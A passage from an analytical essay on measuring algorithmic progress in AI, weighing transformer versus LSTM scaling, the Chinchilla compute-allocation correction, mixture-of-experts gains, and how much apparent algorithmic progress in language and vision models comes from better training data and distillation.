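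Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and schedule. Based on the gains from testing each change separately, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the researchers measured a combined gain of only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one old part in a new system can therefore exaggerate the new part's contribution.

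The measured overlap between the gains depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. For the modern transformer against an LSTM, the fitted curves give 7.9 and the individual runs 5.9, both far below the 21.7 predicted from the separate gains.

### The curves for the two architectures

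In their main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing width on web text. They took the lowest loss reached at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Network | Constant | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
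| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The LSTM has a lower constant, so it would perform better with very little compute, but the curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, far below anything in the experiment.

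Gundlach and colleagues describe the 77-fold gain as slightly larger than earlier estimates, including a 60-fold gain they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is below 10-fold in both versions of their paper. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* comes closer, with an estimate of 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 FLOP.

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and replacing AdamW with SGD hardly changed it either. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the smaller improvements as worth a constant factor. This approximation is reasonable, but a difference of even 0.004 in the exponent would make the modern transformer's advantage roughly twice as large in a large 2023 run as in their small runs.

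### Kaplan's balance and Chinchilla's

The other gain that grew with compute came from the Chinchilla correction, which changed how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later studies traced the 2020 error to the use of small models, a failure to count some of their parameters, and a warm-up phase of training that was the same length regardless of the size of the run.

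Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of the error by assuming that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters and only 40 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.23, of which 0.44 is due to the shortage of text and 0.10 to the limited size of the model. The best division of the same budget is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.14. The common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter would give 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. With the best division, a developer could reach a loss of 2.23 using 3.4 times less compute.

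The saving is close to zero at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules give nearly the same loss, but it reaches a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and 7 at 10^23. The mistake may have lasted until 2022 because, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests, it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

Some of this gain is hypothetical. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule the developers of many models followed, and nobody could have followed Kaplan's before it was published in 2020.

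### What the gains add up to

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. They also included a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token.

| Change | Gain at the compute levels of 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
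| From an LSTM to a Retro transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| From a dense model to a mixture of experts | 2 | 9% |
| All the smaller components together | 1.3 | 3% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, and the gains from both grow with compute. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold. Cheaper hardware would have given a gain of about 32-fold over ten years, so a small laboratory may have gained less from better methods than from cheaper hardware. At the largest laboratories, the same published ideas made training thousands of times more efficient.

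Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into pieces) and many small inventions could explain the difference, as could a small error in their exponents.

The size of the gain also depends on which network's compute is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by fixing the old network's compute, but their total fits a definition that fixes the new network's compute. According to the published coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a well-balanced Retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the 1,309 they report for the first two changes together. If the LSTM has the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, a transformer could match it with about 1/230 of the compute. Both ratios come from the same pair of curves. The larger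 is how many times more compute a laboratory in 2023 would have needed to match the transformer's performance without using one, and the smaller is how many times less it would have needed with a transformer if LSTM performance had been enough.

### The choice of reference model

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, because their advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Their advantage over a dense transformer stays at a factor of two, so the rate of improvement by that measure is zero.

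Both measurements are correct. The first shows how much compute the transformer saves a laboratory that keeps scaling up, and the second shows that nobody has invented anything new in the meantime. A study that fits one yearly rate to models from 2012 to 2023 mixes the two, because the early models are mostly recurrent networks and the later ones are mostly transformers. Its rate may therefore not describe progress relative to today's models.

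### How far the extrapolation can go

The 1,309-fold gain depends on the extrapolated loss of an LSTM trained with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten million times the compute of the largest runs in the experiment. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Changing the assumed irreducible loss affected the total much less.

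The published confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent, 0.067 ± 0.001, reflects only how closely the points follow a line and does not capture this uncertainty. Many of the points also come from the same training runs, so they are not independent.

Several choices may have held the LSTMs back. The largest LSTM is 384 units wide and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table that represents the vocabulary takes up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, the table takes up less than half of the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues reached misleading conclusions about scaling partly because they used small models with large vocabulary tables, which is a reason to be wary of exponents measured on even smaller models. During training, the LSTMs also learned from their errors over only the preceding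 32 tokens, whereas the transformers could use up to 128.

Gundlach and colleagues made a serious attempt to compare the networks fairly. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths for every type of network. They followed the settings of Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), who had shown that a carefully tuned plain LSTM could beat newer, more complicated designs. They also tried two layers, which did worse at every scale and had a lower exponent. The recommended dropout hurt the LSTM, so they removed it, which lowered the loss of a small model from 6.5 to 5.9. But a change that large also shows how much old training settings can hurt an LSTM on modern data, and Gundlach and colleagues say that other settings might reduce the gap or even change the exponent.

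Other features of the experiment probably favour the LSTM. In passages of only 128 tokens, a transformer can make little use of its direct access to distant words. FLOP counts also don't reflect the delay from processing words one after another, as an LSTM must, which would have made a run of 10^25 FLOP extremely slow. The transformer's exponent looks sound, since an independent study with the same tokeniser and similar data found values between 0.092 and 0.106.

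The rise from 7.9 to 29 is therefore fairly good evidence that the gain grows with compute, at least for small models of these designs. The figure of 1,309 is much less reliable and could plausibly be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Earlier studies of the exponent

Before this experiment, researchers disagreed about whether architecture affects the exponent. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that changing the architecture barely altered it in several kinds of task, and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found the same in translation. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers' loss fell faster than LSTMs' in acoustic modelling, which deals with the sounds of speech. Tay and colleagues (2022) compared a wider range of designs and found that which one performed best could change with scale.

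There is also a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model in which predicting text requires many separate skills, each of which a network either has or hasn't learned. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and their frequencies follow a power law. In this model, a network learns a skill once it has seen enough examples of it, so more training text lets it learn rarer skills. How fast the loss falls then depends on how quickly the skills become rarer, which is a property of language. A better architecture can learn more of the skills from the same text, but this lowers the constant in the scaling law without changing the exponent.

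An LSTM could still have a lower exponent if it did progressively worse on rarer skills. This is plausible because many rare skills may depend on words far back in the text, which an LSTM's fixed-size summary tends to lose. The theory can't show whether this happens, because it treats all skills as equally hard apart from their frequency.

### Newer recurrent and hybrid networks

More recent studies compare the transformer with recurrent networks that process a whole passage in parallel during training, and they use far larger training runs, of up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In the largest of these comparisons, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, a modern version of the LSTM, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every compute budget. The team used the same data and training recipe for both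 designs, but it includes the xLSTM's developers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

At 22 tokens per parameter, the total loss fell with almost equal exponents, 0.050 for transformers and 0.047 for xLSTMs. This small difference may not be real, because Beck and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss in this fit. The irreducible part is a larger share of a lower loss, so the network with the lower loss would get a slightly lower exponent even if both reducible losses fell equally fast.

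Most of the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from its recurrent layers, which use less compute than attention and so let a developer train a larger model with the same total compute. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTMs and the best transformers of the same size had about the same loss, and that the xLSTM's advantage grew with the length of the training passages, because attention uses especially large amounts of compute on long passages. They cite two smaller studies with compatible results. One found that other designs whose compute grows only in proportion to passage length scaled about as well as transformers, and the other found that hybrids with attention could do better.

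Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, tested such a hybrid by replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in a transformer called Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet layers, a recent recurrent design. They trained the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent version at seven sizes up to about 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. The table gives the exponent for each network when developers divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens. For Olmo, this exponent is αβ / (α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β is the exponent for tokens.

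| Study | Network | Its exponent | Transformer's exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Recurrent network with Gated DeltaNet | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Hybrid | 0.111 | 0.115 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different text and formulas. The differences in Merrill and colleagues' study are within the margin of error, but that margin is wide enough that a modest real difference is possible.

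For a more precise comparison, they gave all three networks the same exponents, 0.22 for both parameters and tokens, and refitted the constants. The constant for data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so low, this 12% difference means that the transformer needs (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or 1.8, times as much text as the hybrid for the same reduction in loss. A full-scale test gave a similar result. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched the corresponding Olmo 3 model's loss on Common Crawl with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.

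These results suggest that recurrence was not the LSTM's main weakness. The xLSTM and the purely recurrent Olmo network replace attention with recurrent layers but keep much of the transformer's overall structure, a deep stack that alternates layers for mixing information between words with layers that process each word separately. The one-layer LSTM has no such stack. Similarly, ConvNeXt matched vision transformers on images by borrowing most of their design except attention. If the same explanation holds for text, the growing gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured comes from the transformer's whole design, and attention may account for only a small part of it. Nobody has yet tested this by adding the transformer's other features to an old LSTM one at a time and measuring the exponent after each step.

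### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the best candidate for a second architectural gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain is larger and not constant. It cites one study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and another that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP.

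The sevenfold estimate comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers found that the gain grows as a model activates a smaller share of its experts and, for a given design, as compute increases. Their fitted formula seems to imply that the gain rises by about 60% for every hundredfold increase in compute. By comparison, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about fivefold when the transformer's compute grows a hundredfold.

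Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction on a larger model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active for any one token. After training on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, while using less than a seventh of the compute. This result supports the predicted size of the gain, but one comparison isn't enough to confirm how the gain grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law.

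Replacing the factor of two with seven would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, about half of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. But the total covers progress up to 2023, and developers mostly adopted the most efficient of these designs, which use many small experts, after 2023. Comparisons in FLOP also overstate the efficiency of mixtures of experts, because a developer needs enough memory for all 17.5 billion parameters even though each token uses only a twentieth of them.

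## How much of what is counted as better algorithms is better data?

Ho and colleagues' formula includes the number of tokens in a training set but not their quality. If a laboratory trains the same transformer a few years later on the same amount of better-chosen text, the formula attributes the improvement to its year term, so it looks like progress in algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for images also counts training examples without regard to their quality. Software labelled many of the huge image collections that companies built after 2015, and it made a lot of mistakes. Each image was probably worth less than the formula assumes, so here the year term may understate progress in methods rather than overstate it.

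Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to suspect that data matter a great deal for text. Its best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including training after the main run, makes models ten times more efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million, and the essay attributes the rest to better data and to innovations whose gains grow with scale. But the size of the factor depends heavily on the tenfold guess. At threefold a year, it would be only about 700.

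### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately, instead of treating everything other than compute as algorithms. In his main example, two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2, have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. He credits this almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages.

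Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one, and Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Part of what he calls data progress is therefore a closer match between the training text and the tests. He also points to spending on labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

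Millidge says he is fairly sure from experience but presents no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example mixes the quality of the text with its quantity, and more text also means more compute. Laboratories' spending on expert data shows that they value it, but not how much it contributes compared with a better optimiser. Millidge also thinks that algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025 than in 2022–2024, when core architectures and training methods hardly changed.

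In a forum discussion of the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one reader noted that an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues explained all but a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain without counting better data. Taken naively, that would mean better data contributed at most a factor of three over 11 years. But both studies measure how well a model predicts text, and better data probably help more on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A coauthor of the Gundlach study replied that the team does not claim that data must fill the remaining gap, or that its results explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

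This limits what Millidge can claim. Exam-style questions in the training data would do little to help a model predict old *Wall Street Journal* articles, so they can't explain much of the 22,000. Wikipedia in the training data can explain more of it, as the fall in perplexity on WikiText showed. His argument applies better to estimates based on benchmarks, as most recent ones are.

### Changing the text and nothing else

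The obvious test is to change the training text while keeping the model and training recipe fixed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that does this. Entrants select training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, train a standard transformer with prescribed settings, and score it on 53 tasks. The Core score in the table covers 22 of those tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The models in the table all have about 7 billion parameters.

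| Training text | Tokens used in training | Core score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 138 billion | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 138 billion | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 138 billion | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 138 billion | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 138 billion | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 138 billion | 44.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 276 billion | 48.9 |
| Llama 2's private dataset | 2 trillion | 49.2 |

Li and colleagues built the DCLM-Baseline dataset themselves. They extracted the text from web pages more carefully, removed spam and duplicates, and then kept the top 10% of what remained, as ranked by a simple classifier. They had trained the classifier to recognise text resembling two sources, a collection of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the Core score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. Adding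 books, Wikipedia and similar sources to the finished dataset lowered the score of a smaller model from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same addition improved models trained on the older datasets.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gain. When Li and colleagues removed training passages that overlapped with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

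After training on 276 billion tokens of the better text, Li and colleagues' model roughly matched Llama 2 on Core and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, with a seventh of the compute. A longer run came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a tenfold gain from the same study, but add that most of the older web datasets in it differed in efficiency by no more than about a factor of three. In their own rough total for small models, they allow a factor of three for data.

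The sevenfold figure probably overstates what the text alone achieved. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 14 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, to get a small model that takes little compute to run. At that point more text improves a model only slightly, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Llama 2 was also trained on a different mixture of material, and Li and colleagues say their models are weaker at code and mathematics than comparable ones.

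*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a later study from Apple, avoids this problem by fitting scaling laws to each dataset. It covers more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Its method takes sample questions from the training portions of benchmarks, finds web pages that resemble them, and trains a classifier to pick out similar pages. Training on the selected pages matched the performance of DCLM-Baseline with 2.1 times less compute, and that of the unfiltered pool with 4.7 times less. These figures imply that DCLM-Baseline itself needs only about 2.2 times less compute than the pool, which had already gone through basic cleaning.

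The Apple experiment also shows how closely data quality depends on the test. Models trained on text chosen to match the ten scored benchmarks did best on them but lost some broader ability. Models trained on text chosen to match 39 other benchmarks still equalled or beat the baselines on the original ten, so the gain did not come only from tailoring the data to the test.

Newer datasets continue to bring gains of a similar size. *FLUX* (2026) compares its own dataset with DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb, a large filtered web collection. A 530-million-parameter model trained on FLUX averaged 48.2% over nine benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb averaged 48.1% and needed about 3.6 times as much compute. FLUX led DCLM-Baseline by only 1.1 points at both model sizes, which by the same reckoning is equivalent to using roughly a third more compute.

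Even a fixed recipe can favour one dataset over another. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) is a set of reference models for comparing datasets. Its developers chose the settings in trials on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, then applied them to other datasets without retuning. They caution that the results show the effect of swapping datasets under that protocol, not the best result each dataset could achieve. Wightman and colleagues ran into the same problem with image networks.

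### Crossing old and new text with old and new methods

Replacing only the text gives the value of better data but nothing to compare it with. Published models rarely help, because their developers changed both. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, is a good example. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Gopher reaches the same score on a common-sense test as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and takes this as evidence of better methods. The essay's author replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right. (By its own note, an AI model wrote most of the comment.)

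As a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training an architecture and recipe from 2022 and another from 2025 on data from each of those years, all with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) ran a small version in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. Every model used the same tokeniser and passages of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

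At 10^19 FLOP, changing the datasets gave the same gain as using 12.0 times more compute, and changing the recipes gave the same gain as using 3.7 times more. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 65% of the combined gain.

They also describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a score for the recipe to a score for the dataset explains 88% of the variation among the 49 combinations. But the gains appear to overlap more than that. Independent gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes would multiply to 44-fold, while they report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, better recipes add a factor of just 1.25 once the new data are in place. A Shapley calculation then attributes 72% of the joint gain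 to data. Whether or not the gains are independent, data account for more than half of the total in this experiment.

Newer text was not always better. Models trained on The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, presumably because such material hardly helps with everyday English questions. The Pile might have come out ahead on a programming test. The factor for recipes is also more uncertain than its error bars show, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

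One reader objected that the researchers should have measured perplexity, which they had avoided because the models were trained on different datasets. Such models can be compared on a single text that none of them has seen, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company has tracked its models this way for years. But the text favours models whose training data most resembles it, so differences between the datasets still affect the comparison. Reporting perplexity alongside the original measure would show how much the answer depends on the test.

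Scale is a more serious limitation. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit unusually from clean text because they have little capacity to spare, whereas a large model can learn from poorer text too. Strict filtering would also leave a large model with so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The Apple study partly supports this, since the best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to a projected 30% at 10^23. Yet the method kept a 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold advantage over strong baselines at every scale tested.

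The experiment could also miss much of the benefit of better methods. Patel and Han think the main contribution of research on models was to make larger training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and fitting the work into the available memory. Runs of up to 10^19 FLOP are too small to show much of this benefit, although even at this scale the GPT-3 recipe became unstable when trained on the Pile. The series also begins with GPT-2, so it leaves out the move from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

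*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an independent guess that is fairly close. It attributes nanochat's ability to match GPT-2 so cheaply to a factor of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from better use of the chips. On a log scale, data accounts for 56% of the first two factors combined. But the author did not test these numbers, and chose them partly to multiply to the right total.

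### Learning from a larger model

Some of the best training data now come from other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so the student also learns which other words were plausible. With synthetic data, the teacher generates text, and the student trains on that text instead of the probabilities.

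DistilBERT, a 2019 model, is the standard example. Its teacher was BERT, a Google transformer that learned by filling in missing words. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, kept 97% of its capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train it. A study that records each model's own training compute would show a reduction of about 33-fold within roughly a year.

Yet nobody could have trained DistilBERT without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of compute to train, the pair took 103, so the first small model saved no training compute. Developers save compute only when they reuse BERT as the teacher. Training BERT once and then ten such students would take 130 units, or 13 per student, which is 7.7 times less than training BERT ten times.

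Another weakness of the 33-fold figure is that DistilBERT performed slightly worse than BERT. The last few points on a benchmark usually take the most compute, so an ordinary small model could presumably also have reached 97% of BERT's score with much less compute than BERT used. The gain from distillation itself must therefore be smaller than 33-fold, though these numbers don't show by how much.

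Distillation saves money for a company that wants a cheap model. It does not help the company with the largest budget train a model better than any before it, because no better teacher exists. Multiplying that company's compute by an efficiency gain that comes partly from distillation would therefore overstate its effective compute.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that major companies routinely train small models on the output of their largest ones, and that smaller firms can in effect multiply their compute severalfold in the same way. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly with its models. Patel's June 2026 essay *The sample efficiency black hole* treats fast imitation as evidence that the gains come from data. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a rival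 can copy data through a public service but not a training recipe. The speed of imitation is suggestive, but recipes also spread through published papers and when researchers change employers.

Distillation can't explain all the rapid progress that researchers have measured. Epoch AI notes that some studies still find very fast rates after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. A forecaster could also reasonably count a new method of producing data as either better data or a better algorithm. For example, Colin Raffel's group built FineInstructions, a dataset of 300 billion tokens, by turning real users' questions into templates and matching them to passages from existing documents. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, February 2026*, says that it works much better than earlier ways of rephrasing web text for training models to follow instructions.

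### Images

In image recognition, much of the gain from data came from quantity, which Erdil and Besiroglu's formula does count. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a standard network on Google's collection of 300 million images, in which about a fifth of the labels were wrong. After further training on ImageNet, the network scored 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Performance on other tasks, such as locating objects, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images.

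The gain of 1.7 points from more than 200 times as many images was modest, partly because the network was too small to make full use of them. In *Big Transfer* (BiT), Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) found that larger datasets helped mainly larger networks. Their biggest network scored 85.4% after training on 14 million images and 87.5% after training on 300 million. Vision transformers later depended even more on large datasets. Data and compute are complements here, as compute and methods are in the invented accuracy table.

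Noisy Student applies a form of distillation to images, but with a student at least as large as the teacher. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) had one network label 300 million unlabelled images, then trained another on those images and ImageNet, using augmentation and dropout to make the student's task harder. They repeated the process with each student as the next teacher. The largest network reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. The comparison does not show how much of the 2.9-point gain came from the extra images, the procedure or the additional compute, including the compute for the teachers.

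The clearest evidence about quality comes from models that learn from captions. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, and matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of the language competition, kept CLIP's architecture, training procedure and compute fixed and varied only the selection of pairs. A model trained on the best selection, about 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion pairs, reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model. In a study that counted only compute and release dates, that 3.7-point gain would look like two years of better algorithms.

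### The test at full scale

No published study seems to have tested old and new methods on both old and new data at anything near commercial scale. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was 10^19 FLOP, about 1/1,300 of the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable 2023 model. Li and colleagues' longest run took about 10^23 FLOP, but they varied only the training text. A full test would need at least four large runs, each with its own tuned settings, and would have to count the compute used by any teacher model that helped produce the newer data.

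Secrecy is as much of an obstacle as cost. Li and colleagues note that even companies that publish their models' parameters, such as Meta and Mistral, describe the training text only in outline. An outside group can rebuild the architecture but not the dataset, so it can't tell which of the two made the model good. Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026) reports that developers found Llama 3 unusually easy to extend to long documents, but could not tell whether the data or the design was responsible because the data are private. Ai2 trained its own models on known data and found that several small architectural choices, taken together, made them much harder to extend.

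## Why do the proportions differ between vision and language?

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of the progress in image classification to better methods, depending on the pair of models. Ho and colleagues attribute only 5% to 40% of the progress in language modelling to better methods. The scaling figures look further apart than they are because Erdil and Besiroglu list data separately from compute, whereas Ho and colleagues combine larger models and more data. If data and compute are combined for vision too, scaling accounts for 29% to 75% of the gain, compared with 60% to 95% in language.

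Yet methods seem to have improved at about the same speed in both fields, with halving times of about nine months for images and eight for text. This suggests that the shares differ mainly because spending on language models grew faster, rather than because their methods improved more slowly. This inference comes from comparing the two studies, neither of which tested it, and it seems to be about half right.

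### The same years side by side

The two ranges exaggerate the difference because they come from pairs of models separated by different lengths of time. The 5% for language comes from two models published less than five months apart, the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, while every pair in the vision study spans at least three years. The table compares language and vision pairs that start in 2012 and end at about the same time. The 2012 language model is a small recurrent network.

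| End of period | Vision pair | Share of scaling | Language pair | Share of scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015–2016 | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 35% | Recurrent network to LSTM | 59% |
| 2019 | AlexNet to BiT-L | 59% | Recurrent network to GPT-2 | 75% |
| 2020 | AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 56% | Recurrent network to GPT-3 | 81% |
| 2021–2022 | AlexNet to ViT-e | 58% | Recurrent network to Gopher | 78% |

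Scaling has a larger share in language than in vision in every row, by 16 to 25 points. The gap is already 24 points in the first row, which ends before the huge training runs that made language models famous. This early gap comes mostly from data. More training text accounts for 46.5 of scaling's 59 points in language, and a larger model for only 12.7. Data could not contribute in vision because AlexNet and ResNet-50 used the same training images.

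The gap nearly disappears if we divide the growth in effective compute instead of the gain in score. Compute then accounts for 55% of the growth in vision (from AlexNet to ViT-H/14) and 58% in language (from 2014 to 2023). Uncertainty in the halving times alone means the share could be anywhere from 33% to 78% in vision and from 45% to 73% in language, so the evidence doesn't establish that the two fields differ on this measure.

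### Did compute for language grow faster?

The table below lists the largest model in each field up to a given year, based on Epoch AI's database of training compute. It excludes vision models that generate video or are built on top of a language model.

| By the end of | Largest vision model | FLOP | Largest language model | FLOP | Language ÷ vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Google's unsupervised feature learner | 6.0 × 10^17 | A recurrent network from 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.09 |
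| 2016 | NASv3, an architecture search | 2.2 × 10^21 | GNMT, Google's translation system | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3 |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 2.6 × 10^22 | T5-11B | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 5.8 × 10^22 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 34 |
| 2024 | ViT-22B | 1.9 × 10^23 | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 200 |

In the five years after 2019, the compute used in the largest language training run grew more than 1,000-fold, while the compute used in the largest vision run grew about sevenfold. Most of this growth came from higher spending, which Epoch AI credits with most of the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute across all fields since 2010.

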